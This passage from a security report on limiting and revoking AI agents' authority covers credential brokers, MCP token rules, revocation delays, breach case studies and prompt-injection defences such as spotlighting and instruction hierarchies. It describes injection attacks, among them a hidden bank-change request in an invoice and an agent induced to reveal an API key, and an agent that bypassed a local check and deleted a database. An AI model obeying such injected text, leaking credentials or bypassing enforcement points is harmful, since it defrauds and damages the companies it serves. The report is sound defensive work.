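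Any service that checks macaroons in this way needs K, so it can also create them. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead. A service can verify a Biscuit token with a public key, which cannot be used to create one. This suits a company with many services that do not fully trust each other.

Narrowing a token locally is fast and works when the token service is down, but the company may have no central record of who received which version. Unless somebody adds a restriction that ties it to a key, a narrowed token is still a bearer token, so a thief could use it to pay Harlow Seals up to €5,000.

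### Keeping secrets away from the model

Anything in the prompt can end up in the model's output, so a prompt should never contain a password or token. Otherwise, an attacker could obtain the credential by injecting an instruction to include it in an email. Many older services accept only a fixed password or API key, which makes a leak worse.

A credential broker holds these secrets for the agent. The model generates a tool call without a credential, and the agent's software passes the call to the broker. The broker identifies the agent, checks whether it may make this call, adds the secret and sends the request. It then removes anything secret from the result before returning it. Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems built this way. MiniScope handles an agent's requests during a session without giving the agent any reusable credential. In SUDP, a user approves a standardised description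 of one operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials performs only the operation described.

A broker makes secrets harder to steal but does not prevent a manipulated agent from using them. If the broker fulfils every request, it becomes a confused deputy with access to everything. It also concentrates the company's secrets in one place, so it needs stronger protection than any single agent. It protects only the secrets it holds. A broker for PocketOS's database password would have made no difference while the agent could read a file containing another token with full access.

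### Deciding outside the model

An attacker who controls the model's output also controls every check the model performs. *Delegation Without Trust* therefore proposes judging an agent system as if an attacker had written all of the model's output. A well-designed system should still keep the agent within the authority it received. Filters that look for injected instructions fail this test because they sometimes miss one.

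Surapani and colleagues argue for authorising each tool call when the agent makes it, instead of granting broad trust at the start of a session. At the time of the call, the system knows the target and the values, and it can check whose authority the agent is using and for what task.

The company can place an enforcement point in the agent's own software, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the service that owns the data. A check in the agent's software covers only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that can run commands on a computer can bypass it. The PocketOS agent used such a command to send its request directly to Railway's API. A gateway works better if the network blocks every other route. The service receives every request but may have little information about the task behind it. The pump maker can use a gateway to check whether the call fits the agent's task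 and rely on the payment service to enforce the fixed limits.

Some limits depend on what other agents have done, which can't be checked from a single token. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who authorises the purchase of one item. The agent delegates the job to two others and allows each to buy one, so together they can buy two without either exceeding its limit. At the pump maker, 20 copies of the agent with a limit of €10,000 per payment could queue €200,000 in a minute. The payment service needs a shared daily limit, and it has to check what remains and reserve the payment amount in one indivisible step so that two copies cannot both claim the last €10,000. It should also recognise a retry by an identifier that stays the same across attempts. This is harder with an agent, because after a timeout it may split the payment or change its details, making the second attempt look like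 a new request.

### Testing a broker against a hijacked agent

In August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi of the security company VotalAI published *Delegation Without Trust*, which tries to measure how much these controls help. It first examines whether common tools for building agents limit a hijacked agent by default. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph with a scripted agent that made calls outside its task, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the paper's eight requirements, which include narrowing permissions at each delegation, binding tokens to their holders and checking calls outside the model. MCP partly met some of them. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen don't claim to be authorisation systems, so the result shows what developers must add themselves.

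They then built a broker in about 160 lines of Python. At each delegation, it issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and tied to the receiving agent, and it checks every tool call. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions. With a shared broad token, it could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment.

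The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the 8,100 is the size of the environment that Dantuluri and Sundi built, and a larger one would have made the shared token look even worse. Their more useful result is that the reach of a compromised sub-agent depends on its task and does not grow with the company's systems. The 2.6 microseconds covers only the check, run on a laptop, so a real broker that has to contact other services over a network will be slower. No experiment included a live model. VotalAI sells a product based on the same principles.

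This kind of broker cannot stop misuse within the scope it has granted. If the payables agent may pay any supplier on record up to €10,000, an attacker can still make it pay a fraudulent invoice from one of those suppliers. Preventing that requires checking where the values in a call came from, or having a person review the payment.

In one further test, an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity was able to use the victim's stolen token, as Dantuluri and Sundi expected. Binding a token to an agent is therefore only as reliable as the method for authenticating the agent's running copies.

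### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so its rules on tokens matter. The current version went live on 28 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Tool servers that agents reach over the web should follow its rules if they support authorisation. Tool servers that run on the same machine as the agent and communicate through standard input and output should instead take their credentials from the environment, which in practice often means a stored key.

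When an agent's software contacts a protected server without a token, the server rejects the request and returns the location where the software can get one, ideally along with the scopes it needs. The software must then identify the server in the `resource` parameter from RFC 8707, even if the token service does not support that parameter. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires each server to reject tokens that were not issued for it, which guards against reuse at the wrong service. A server that calls another service must obtain its own token and must not pass on the agent's.

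The rules against token theft are weaker. They recommend that token services issue short-lived tokens but do not require it, and the two documents mention neither mutual TLS nor DPoP. A thief with a token for one server can use it there until it expires. *Delegation Without Trust* adds that the rules do not require an agent to narrow the permissions it delegates to another agent or to record the delegation chain.

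MCP has also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, the open registration method that South criticised. The preferred replacement identifies each program by a web address where the program publishes its details, so the server's operator at least has a domain to look up.

For companies, the most useful addition may be *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, a Model Context Protocol extension that became stable in June 2026. Ordinarily, each employee approves each tool server separately in a browser. With the extension, an administrator sets the policy once in the company's identity provider. According to MCP.Directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026), after an employee signs in, the identity provider issues a signed statement through a token exchange, and the agent's software trades the statement for an access token. In the version that Anthropic documents for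 Claude, the tool provider's authorisation server checks the statement's issuer, signature, type, audience, client, expiry and ID before issuing the token. Employees no longer have to judge consent screens, but a careless policy affects all of them at once.

Many servers do not follow the rules. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, which found that more than 40% offered their tools without authentication. The survey also found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers it tested. The pump maker should test a tool server before connecting it, even if its documentation mentions OAuth.

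### Choosing scopes before the plan is known

Somebody has to choose the scope that all these mechanisms enforce, which is harder for an open-ended job than for routine invoices. Suppose the head of accounts payable asks the agent to find out why the company paid Harlow Seals twice in October and to fix it. Until the agent investigates, nobody knows whether it will need the ledger, the mailbox or the delivery records, or whether it will have to email the supplier or correct an entry. A token that covers every possibility would resemble the one at PocketOS, but a narrower one might not let the agent finish the job.

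Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising such work in stages. The agent first receives limited access to explore, uses what it learns to choose a plan, and requests further permissions separately. For the double payment, it could start by reading the October entries and messages from that one supplier. This stage still carries some risk because the messages may contain injected instructions.

A plan can require permissions that the task itself doesn't. For example, an agent could prepare a report from approved records on the company's own machines, or it could retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan needs every permission the agent would request for it, but the first needs far fewer. If G is the set of permissions the agent already has and A(π) is the set that plan π requires, the agent should look for a plan of adequate quality with A(π) ⊆ G, and ask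 for more permissions only if it finds none. Some plans are hard to rank, such as one that needs sensitive files inside the company and another that shares less sensitive data with an outsider.

Software can choose the scope automatically, for example by matching a task's description to a list of permissions. If a model does the matching, it can choose too broad a scope. A macaroon prevents anyone from widening that scope further, but it does not correct the original choice.

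MCP allows an agent to start with few permissions and request more as needed. If a token lacks a necessary scope, the server refuses the call and lists the scopes required. The agent's software can then request a new token, normally with all the scopes it requested before plus the new ones. This avoids repeated interruptions, but a token can accumulate permissions over a long session. To limit this, the pump maker could start each task with a new token. Its token service should never grant permissions beyond those in the register, because a manipulated agent can also request more. When the agent is working alone at night, MCP lets its software either request the extra scope or give up, but it is safer to give up and leave the invoice for Maria.

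A clerk who receives 90 requests in a morning will probably stop reading them. Zhou and Zhang propose grouping related calls into one request and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. The company can also improve its first guess at the scopes an agent needs by comparing those it granted with those the agent used over a few months. It should be careful with rare but legitimate operations, such as entering a credit note, and send any refused call to a clerk so that the work still gets done.

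## Revoking access and confirming that the agent has stopped

At 10:00 Maria notices that the payables agent has queued six payments to a supplier the pump maker has not used for years. She doesn't know whether the agent made a mistake, read a malicious email or had its credentials stolen. In each case the company should stop the agent before investigating. It can withdraw the agent's access in several ways, and some take up to an hour longer than others. It also has to confirm that the agent has stopped, because the day's bank run will send payments already in the queue even if the agent's tokens no longer work.

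### Ways to withdraw access

| Method | What happens | How long calls can continue | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The token runs out | For the rest of the token's life | The agent's software may get a new token |
| Token revocation | The token service marks the token invalid | Until each service finds out | Services that never ask will accept the token until it expires |
| Asking the issuer at each use | The service checks with the token service before acting | Only while a cached answer lasts | An extra request for every call |
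| Pushed security signal | The token service notifies the other services | Usually seconds | A lost message leaves access open |
| Disabling the identity | The token service issues the agent no more tokens | Until existing tokens expire | All the agent's legitimate work stops too |
| Limit on operations | The service refuses calls above a fixed number | Until the agent reaches the limit | Busy days can exhaust the limit |

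RFC 7009, the OAuth standard for token revocation, defines how software sends the token service a request to invalidate a token. The request has no immediate effect on a payment service that checks the token's signature and expiry time without contacting the token service. Checking this way is fast, but the payment service will accept a revoked token until it expires.

Token introspection, another OAuth standard, closes this gap. The payment service sends each token it receives to the token service, which replies with whether the token is still active. The payment service can reuse an answer for a few seconds to reduce traffic. If the token service goes down, the payment service must either refuse all calls or accept tokens it can't check.

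With the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, the payment service doesn't have to keep querying the token service. The token service sends a signed message when something changes, such as when it ends an agent's session, and each receiving service acts on it. This uses few resources when nothing is wrong, but it depends on every message arriving.

Disabling the identity matters most when the agent's software holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens. Limiting access tokens to five minutes offers little protection if a thief has also copied the refresh token, because the thief can keep getting new ones. The token service should refuse to issue new access tokens once the identity is disabled.

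Expiry and operation limits work even if nobody has noticed a problem. If the pump maker allows the agent 60 payments a day, the sixty-first fails whether or not Maria is at her desk. Like the shared daily limit on amounts, this count has to cover all running copies of the agent.

### The exposure sum

A simple sum estimates how many calls a misbehaving agent or a thief can make before access ends:

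```
calls = (detection time + decision time + propagation time) × calls per second
```

Detection time runs from the first bad call until somebody notices. Decision time is how long the company then takes to order the revocation, and propagation time is how long the order takes to reach every service that accepts the credential. For an agent that makes two calls a second, the calls after the decision to revoke are:

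| How access ends | Longest delay | Calls after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A 60-minute token runs out | 3,600 seconds | 7,200 |
| A five-minute token runs out | 300 seconds | 600 |
| The service rechecks validity every five seconds | 5 seconds | 10 |

These are worst cases, in which the agent received its token just before the decision. On average, about half the token's life will remain. The figures hold only if the agent cannot get another token.

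The first two terms are often much larger. Suppose Maria takes 20 minutes to notice the odd payments and another 10 to reach the head of accounts payable, who has to approve the shutdown. The agent has made 3,600 calls by then. Replacing five-minute tokens with five-second checks prevents 590 calls, but noticing the payments ten minutes sooner prevents 1,200. The company can also remove most of the decision time by letting any accounts clerk stop the agent without approval, though clerks will occasionally stop it needlessly.

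Slowing the agent down reduces every term. A company with a few hundred suppliers does not need to make two payments a second. At one payment every ten seconds, the agent can make 180 payments in the same half hour.

The sum counts calls but not their effects. Ten payments at the agent's €10,000 limit would still cost the pump maker €100,000. Revocation cannot help against a single irreversible call, such as the one that deleted the PocketOS database. Preventing such a call requires a control that acts beforehand, such as a narrower permission, an approval or a waiting period in which staff can cancel the call.

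### Thefts that went unnoticed

In March 2026, an attacker found a system deployed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and prompted an agent there to reveal the API key for its model provider. METR (2026) reports that the attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR runs large experiments, so heavy use looked normal, and its staff were used to spurious rate-limit errors. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, METR had no way to cap spending on the key. It has since added spending alerts.

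After three weeks of undetected use, revoking a credential in five seconds rather than an hour makes little difference. The attacker had also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to the server. If METR had replaced only the API key, the attacker could have logged back in to the server and might have obtained the new API key.

A larger theft in August 2025 involved Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. Companies using Drift had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and outsiders stole the OAuth tokens that Salesloft held for those connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the theft, states that the thieves used the tokens from at least 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's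 active access and refresh tokens.

CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to its analyst Austin Larsen. Another Google analyst said that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the thieves access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The thieves did not need to manipulate the chat agent.

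Salesloft issued its first alert on 19 August, and Google said the attacks stopped once the two companies revoked access the next day. If Salesloft noticed the thefts shortly before its alert, they had gone undetected for nearly all of the 12 days. Salesloft may have had an earlier chance to detect the intruders. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, states that they had been in Salesloft's development platform between March and June.

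The revocation on 20 August also left some access open. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen. The thieves had also searched the exported records for passwords and cloud access keys. Revoking the Drift tokens did not disable these, so Larsen and colleagues told customers to look for such secrets in their own data and replace any they found.

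### Deleting a connection may leave its token alive

When a company stops using an agent, deleting its account or uninstalling it may not end its access, as two breaches in 2026 show.

The first began at Context.ai, which offered a workspace where AI agents could act in a user's other applications. In March 2026 Context.ai detected and stopped an intrusion, hired investigators and shut down the product's servers. Its *Security Update* (2026) explains that the company learned only on 19 April, after hearing from the cloud company Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the servers could not cancel a copied token, because Google decides whether to accept a token for a Google account.

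One of those users, a Vercel employee, had signed up with a company account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter Vercel's systems and decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings in which applications often keep passwords and API keys. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects, or even their Vercel accounts, would not be enough to protect them. A database password copied from Vercel keeps working until somebody changes it at the database. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, six months after its first bulletin.

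The second breach was at Composio, which connects agents to other companies' applications and stores the credentials for those connections. On 21 May 2026 an attacker got in through an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's systems. Composio (2026) lists 5,001 leaked GitHub connections and a few dozen others. The attacker probably also reached a cache containing 5,241 of the keys that customers use to call Composio's API.

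Composio revoked the leaked connections and, as a precaution, all users' GitHub tokens. It then revoked the cached keys, knowing this might interrupt customers' live systems. At 5 a.m. on 23 May it warned customers that other keys might have leaked, and at 11 p.m. it began deleting every key created before the previous night. Customers had 18 hours to switch to new keys, during which a stolen key might still have worked. A shorter deadline would have reduced that risk but broken more customers' products.

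Composio could cancel most OAuth tokens by calling the provider that had issued them, but most API keys could be cancelled only by their owners. It found that Google refuses to revoke some tokens, including those for applications that a company's administrator has approved for all staff. These tokens remained valid, and an administrator had to remove the application. Composio puts the share of connections it could not revoke at under 5%. It asked more than 50 providers to cancel exposed credentials themselves, and told customers that deleting a connection in Composio does not guarantee that the provider will reject the token.

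Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) describes how one customer disabled all its Composio connections, then independently checked that the tokens Composio reported as revoked no longer worked. The pump maker can prepare for the same situation by adding a field to its register for who can cancel each credential and how, because working that out during an incident would be slow.

### Getting the revocation to every gateway

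A company may use several gateways between its agents and their tools, each of which remembers what an agent may do. A revocation has to reach all of them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide its path into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It places a signed message in a queue.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver verifies and stores it.
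5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent.
6. No further actions by the agent take effect.

A dashboard might report success at the third or fourth stage. To test what happens if the process then breaks, Liu and colleagues set up eight gateways on Amazon's cloud. Two receivers passed revocations to four gateways each. The researchers cut the link between one receiver and its gateways, then revoked the agent's access. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but 112 of the next 225 calls went through and changed files or database records. Once the researchers restored the link, every call failed.

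The result was the same in each of 60 repetitions because the design assigned 112 calls to the disconnected gateways, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. A second test gave ten file and database tasks to a live agent that could react to refusals. The gateways refused all 31 later calls when the revocation reached all the gateways, but the agent made 344 successful calls and 145 changes when the revocation reached only some of them.

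A company can guard against a broken link by having each gateway refuse all calls if it hasn't received a regular message from the token service for, say, 30 seconds. A brief network fault then also stops legitimate work. That is probably acceptable for payments, which can wait an hour, but less so for an agent that answers customers.

To confirm a revocation, Liu and colleagues require a receipt from every gateway and a separate check of the files or records the agent could change. Even then, the confirmation covers only the period the company watched and the gateways it knows about, so an unregistered gateway could still let the agent through.

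### Work that outlives the token

Suppose every gateway rejects the payables agent's requests by 10:01, but the payment service accepted the agent's last request at 9:58 and that payment is waiting for the bank run. The bank run uses the payment service's own credential and does not check the agent's token again, so revoking the agent's access will not stop the payment.

Other work can continue for similar reasons. The agent may have exchanged its token for a second one, with its own expiry time, and given that to a sub-agent. It may also have set a timer to retry a failed payment at noon. South notes that long tasks can outlast their initial access tokens, so companies give agents ways to renew them. The company then has to find and cancel each of these as well.

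Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, examine which signals actually prove that an agent's authority has ended. None of the usual ones is sufficient:

| Signal | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The software acknowledges a cancellation | It received the request or tried to act on it | Work already under way finishes |
| The agent's process exits | One program has ended | Queued jobs, timers and sub-agents elsewhere carry on |
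| The token service confirms revocation | It no longer considers that token valid | Derived tokens, cached permissions and accepted jobs take effect |
| A service reports no unfinished work | Its own queue is empty | A message from another service arrives later |

The last row is easy to overlook. The payment service may report an empty queue just after it sends a job to the purchasing system, and the purchasing system may report an empty queue just before the job arrives. Both reports are correct, but neither includes the job in transit.

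Zhu and Wang call the condition they want "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the original grant of authority, such as the pump maker's permission for the agent to process invoices. Quiescence means that no service can accept another action under that grant, and that the company has accounted for everything accepted earlier. Their procedure has four main steps:

1. The company records that the grant has ended and stops issuing anything under it.
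2. Each service puts up a fence, a rule that refuses any further action that depends on the grant.
3. Each service goes through the work it accepted before the fence and cancels it, records it as done or shows that another valid grant supports it.
4. A coordinator compares the messages that services sent each other with those they received, to find any still in transit.

The coordinator returns one of three verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate. It returns "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, and it never treats a timeout as success. Companies that use outside services will probably get this verdict fairly often, because a service that offers no fence, status query, expiry or final receipt cannot supply the evidence.

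Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in a small simulation without real providers. An action the agent had already scheduled still went ahead in two runs where the operator only cancelled the task, and in one where the company withdrew the grant without fences. In two runs with fences, the service refused the action. All 17 test cases came out as expected. This supports the logic of the procedure, but nobody has shown that it works in a large company. Quiescence also does not reverse completed actions, such as a payment that has reached a thief's bank.

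### Approval pauses, cancellations and timeouts

Many companies rely on the stop controls built into an agent framework, the software that runs the model in a loop. A framework can pause a run until a person approves an action, cancel the run or end it after a set time. Users would reasonably expect nothing consequential to happen during a pause or after a cancellation. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether this holds in six frameworks, starting with small programs that contained no model.

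Five of the six frameworks can pause for human approval before an action: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, allows a review only afterwards. In each of the first five, if the agent requested two actions in one step and only one needed approval, the framework held that action but carried out the other during the pause. At the pump maker, the agent might propose a €9,000 payment to Harlow Seals and an email telling the supplier that the money is on its way. If only the payment needs approval, the email will already have been sent by the time Maria rejects the payment.

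Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph to find when the gap occurs. All 577 actions scheduled alongside the approval request went ahead during the pause, but none of the 694 that came in a later step or depended on the approval did. Developers who control the order of the steps can therefore avoid the problem by placing consequential actions after the approval.

When a model chooses the steps, the risk depends on the task. Khan ran four models in LangGraph, 300 times each, on three tasks selected because they tend to trigger the gap. An action went ahead during an approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs:

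| Model | Runs with an action during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

The overall figure of 18% is not an estimate for ordinary work. In a standard benchmark of customer service tasks, models usually looked things up in parallel but made changes one at a time, so the gap rarely mattered. However, when Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both in the same step in all 500 runs. These models are older than the ones many companies now use, and newer ones may behave differently. The framework's behavior is more predictable, since an action went ahead every time a model requested the risky combination.

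Cancellation was also unreliable. In each of the six frameworks, Khan found at least one way of running a tool in which the action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Often the tool was running on a separate thread that the framework could not interrupt. Timeouts varied more. In some frameworks, the action completed after a timeout had been reported. OpenAI's kit does not accept a timeout for a tool it cannot interrupt, so the developer learns of the limitation in advance.

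When work resumes after an approval, LangGraph reruns the paused step from the beginning, so an email sent earlier in that step goes out twice. Three of the other frameworks avoid this by saving the completed work.

Khan searched public bug reports for similar failures and found 13, which involved repeated actions, failed cancellations and mishandled parallel approvals. None described an action going ahead while a person was deciding. Such cases may be rare in practice, or the people affected may not realise what happened.

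Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that holds each action until somebody decides whether to allow it. With the gate in place, no action went ahead during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. The gate works only if every consequential action has to pass through it. The pump maker's existing payment service is a suitable place for one, because it can hold a payment until Maria approves it, whatever the framework does.

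### Agents that someone else still authorises

Stopping one agent should not necessarily stop every agent it works with. Suppose the payables agent and a purchasing agent both use a document reader, an agent that extracts text from scanned files. If the company withdraws the payables agent's authority and shuts down every agent it uses, the purchasing agent loses its document reader. But if the company leaves the reader running, it might keep working on jobs from the payables agent.

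Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for deciding which agents should lose access. They draw delegations as a graph, with arrows from each agent to those it has authorised. When the company withdraws the delegation e from graph G, the agents that should lose authority are

```
T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected to an original source of authority by a chain of valid delegations, and the backslash means "except those in". So an agent loses authority only if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn delegation. The document reader keeps its authority because it still has a valid chain through the purchasing agent.

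Simpler methods can revoke too much or too little. Shutting down everything below the withdrawn delegation would have stopped the document reader. A search limited to the company's directory could miss a sub-agent run by an outside translation firm, even if the sub-agent's only authority came from the payables agent.

If the company withdraws both delegations to the document reader, it has to remove both from the graph before checking whether any chain to the reader remains. If it examines each delegation separately, it finds a chain through the other one both times and leaves the reader running.

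Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent was shared, meaning it had authority from more than one source. VERA preserved access in all 320 shared-agent cases where shutting down everything below would have wrongly removed it. The runs are not a sample of companies' systems, so they don't indicate how common shared agents are. VERA determines only which agents should lose access, and other systems have to deliver that decision. VERA's rule assumes that any one source of authority is enough, so it would give the wrong answer for an agent that needs two approvals.

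When the payables agent's access is revoked, the document reader may still have a half-finished job from it. The document reader should not complete that job just because the purchasing agent still authorises it to do other work. Zhu and Wang therefore let a job continue only if the company explicitly links it to another grant that is sufficient by itself to authorise the job.

To apply such rules, the company has to keep a record of who granted each permission. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before the company revokes the authority of the agent's manager. The export should go ahead only if the company had also authorised the agent directly. Until the revocation, a list of current permissions looks the same with or without that direct authorisation, so it cannot show whether the export should go ahead.

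Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could make this decision. They gave four models pairs of cases that required opposite answers. When the models saw short extracts from the history, they got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When the researchers supplied the correct decision from a trusted record, the models got 15 or 16 pairs right. A company should therefore compute these decisions from the record.

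### Stopping the payables agent

For the pump maker, a sensible order starts closest to the money:

1. **Block the agent at the payment service.** This takes effect immediately, whatever tokens are in circulation.
2. **Hold the bank run.** A clerk removes the payments the agent queued since its last known good one and releases the rest.
3. **Disable the agent's identity and revoke its tokens.** This includes refresh tokens and any tokens the agent obtained for sub-agents.
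4. **Stop the running copies.** Staff first save the logs and the list of unfinished jobs, which they will need in order to find timers and messages in transit.
5. **Try to use the old access.** An engineer sends a harmless request with a revoked but unexpired token through each gateway. Each should refuse it.
6. **Check the records.** The payment service, ledger and mailbox should show no new actions by the agent or its sub-agents after the block.

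The fifth step needs a token that would still work if it had not been revoked, because an expired token would be refused anyway. The sixth step should continue until after the last time any known job or timer could run. If the agent had scheduled a retry for noon, an empty log at 10:30 would not confirm that it had stopped.

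## Marking outside text as data and training models to treat it so

Revoking access limits the damage after someone notices a problem. The pump maker also wants to stop the invoice with the white type from doing any damage in the first place. Developers can mark outside text so that the model recognises it, train the model to give it less weight, or screen it before the model reads it. These methods make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but a persistent attacker can still get through because of the way a model reads its input.

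### Commands and data in a database

Suppose a web page lets staff search for a supplier by name. A careless programmer builds the database command by pasting in whatever they type:

```
SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'Harlow Seals'
```

If somebody types `x' OR 'a'='a` as the name, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the database returns every supplier. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a placeholder, `WHERE name = ?`, and sending the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it uses the name, so it treats the whole string as a name, which matches no supplier.

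A language model has no point at which instructions end and only data can follow. The pump maker's agent also has to understand what an invoice asks for. It should act on requests such as "pay within 30 days" and "quote our reference", which are grammatically no different from "use our new bank account".

David C calls comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is coming. Attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s. Even with a fix available, it peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of break-ins had led to better defaults. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

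It is less certain whether the problem is permanent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case. A commenter objected that the paper behind this claim is about jailbreaks, in which users themselves get a model to break its rules, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted tokens apart. The commenter may be right, but the pump maker has to plan for the models it can buy now.

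### Marking the text

In 2024, researchers at Microsoft published a set of marking methods that they called spotlighting. There are three versions:

- **Delimiting.** The software puts outside text between two markers, and the system prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who guesses the closing marker can include it in the invoice and continue as if the outside text had ended.
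- **Datamarking.** The software replaces every space in the outside text with an unusual character, as in `We^have^changed^banks`. The mark runs through the whole text, so a fake closing marker achieves nothing.
- **Encoding.** The software converts the text into a code such as Base64, which the model has to decode as it reads. Weaker models make mistakes in the decoding and then do the actual task badly.

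The researchers reported that spotlighting cut the success rate of their attacks from over 50% to under 2% on the GPT models of the time. They did not test it against attackers who kept revising their text to defeat it. Still, marking adds almost no overhead, and David C notes that even enclosing outside text in XML tags can help. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines spotlighting with hardened system prompts and a screening classifier.

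Many products seem to do less. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed. Only 0.2% of the words set a boundary between instructions and outside text. The paper found at least one defensive technique at 35 of the vendors, but most of these relied only on telling the model to keep its system prompt secret, which would not stop an agent from following an instruction in an invoice to change a bank account. The figures are rough because they come from simple pattern matching and because vendors may mark outside text in software that a leaked prompt does not show.

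### Training an order of authority

Marking works only if the model is trained to give marked text less weight. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks text from tools. They trained a model to follow both instructions when a lower-ranked one was compatible with a higher-ranked one, and to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent when they conflicted. They treated any instruction in a tool result as a conflict, so the correct output for an invoice with a hidden request to change banks would be the same as for a clean invoice.

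OpenAI has since repeated this on a larger scale. *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes further training of GPT-5 Mini, a small model, on conflicts that a program can grade automatically. When the researchers put a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model also got better at resisting injections in tool results. Its score for following the system prompt over a conflicting user message rose from 0.84 to 0.95, according to OpenAI, while its score on conflicts between the system prompt and the developer's message stayed at 0.86. The model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against the older o1 fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

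StruQ, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced in 2024, puts the operator's instruction in one section and outside text in a separate data section. Reserved markers divide the two, and the software deletes anything resembling those markers from the outside text. The researchers then trained a model to follow only the instruction section, using examples with stray instructions in the data section. SecAlign, a successor from Berkeley and Meta, trains on pairs of answers to the same poisoned input, making the answer that does the real task more likely and the one that obeys the injection less likely. The division resembles a parameterised query, but the software strictly enforces only the markers. Both sections still reach the model as one sequence, and the model can still follow instructions in the data section.

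A defence that works on known attacks may fail against new ones. Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025 that attacks adapted to a defence could defeat most of the published defences they tested. *RAISED* (2026) presents a more recent training method and reports an attempt to test it with software that improves injections by trial and error. The software never found a promising attack to improve. The paper does not count this as success, since a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and claims only that the method resists fixed attacks.

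Developers can also train a model against an automated attacker. OpenAI built one called GPT-Red, used its injections to train GPT-5.6, and reports that the model became highly resistant to them. The benefit did not clearly carry over to other people's attacks. Schneier quotes a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, in which an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content, which is how an invoice reaches the payables agent.

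### Screening what comes in

A screening classifier is a separate model, or a small add-on to the main one, that estimates whether a text contains an injected instruction. The software can then block the text, warn the model or ask a person. Someone has to choose how suspicious a text must be to trigger this. A strict setting at the pump maker would hold back genuine invoices that say "please note our new address", and a clerk would have to release each one.

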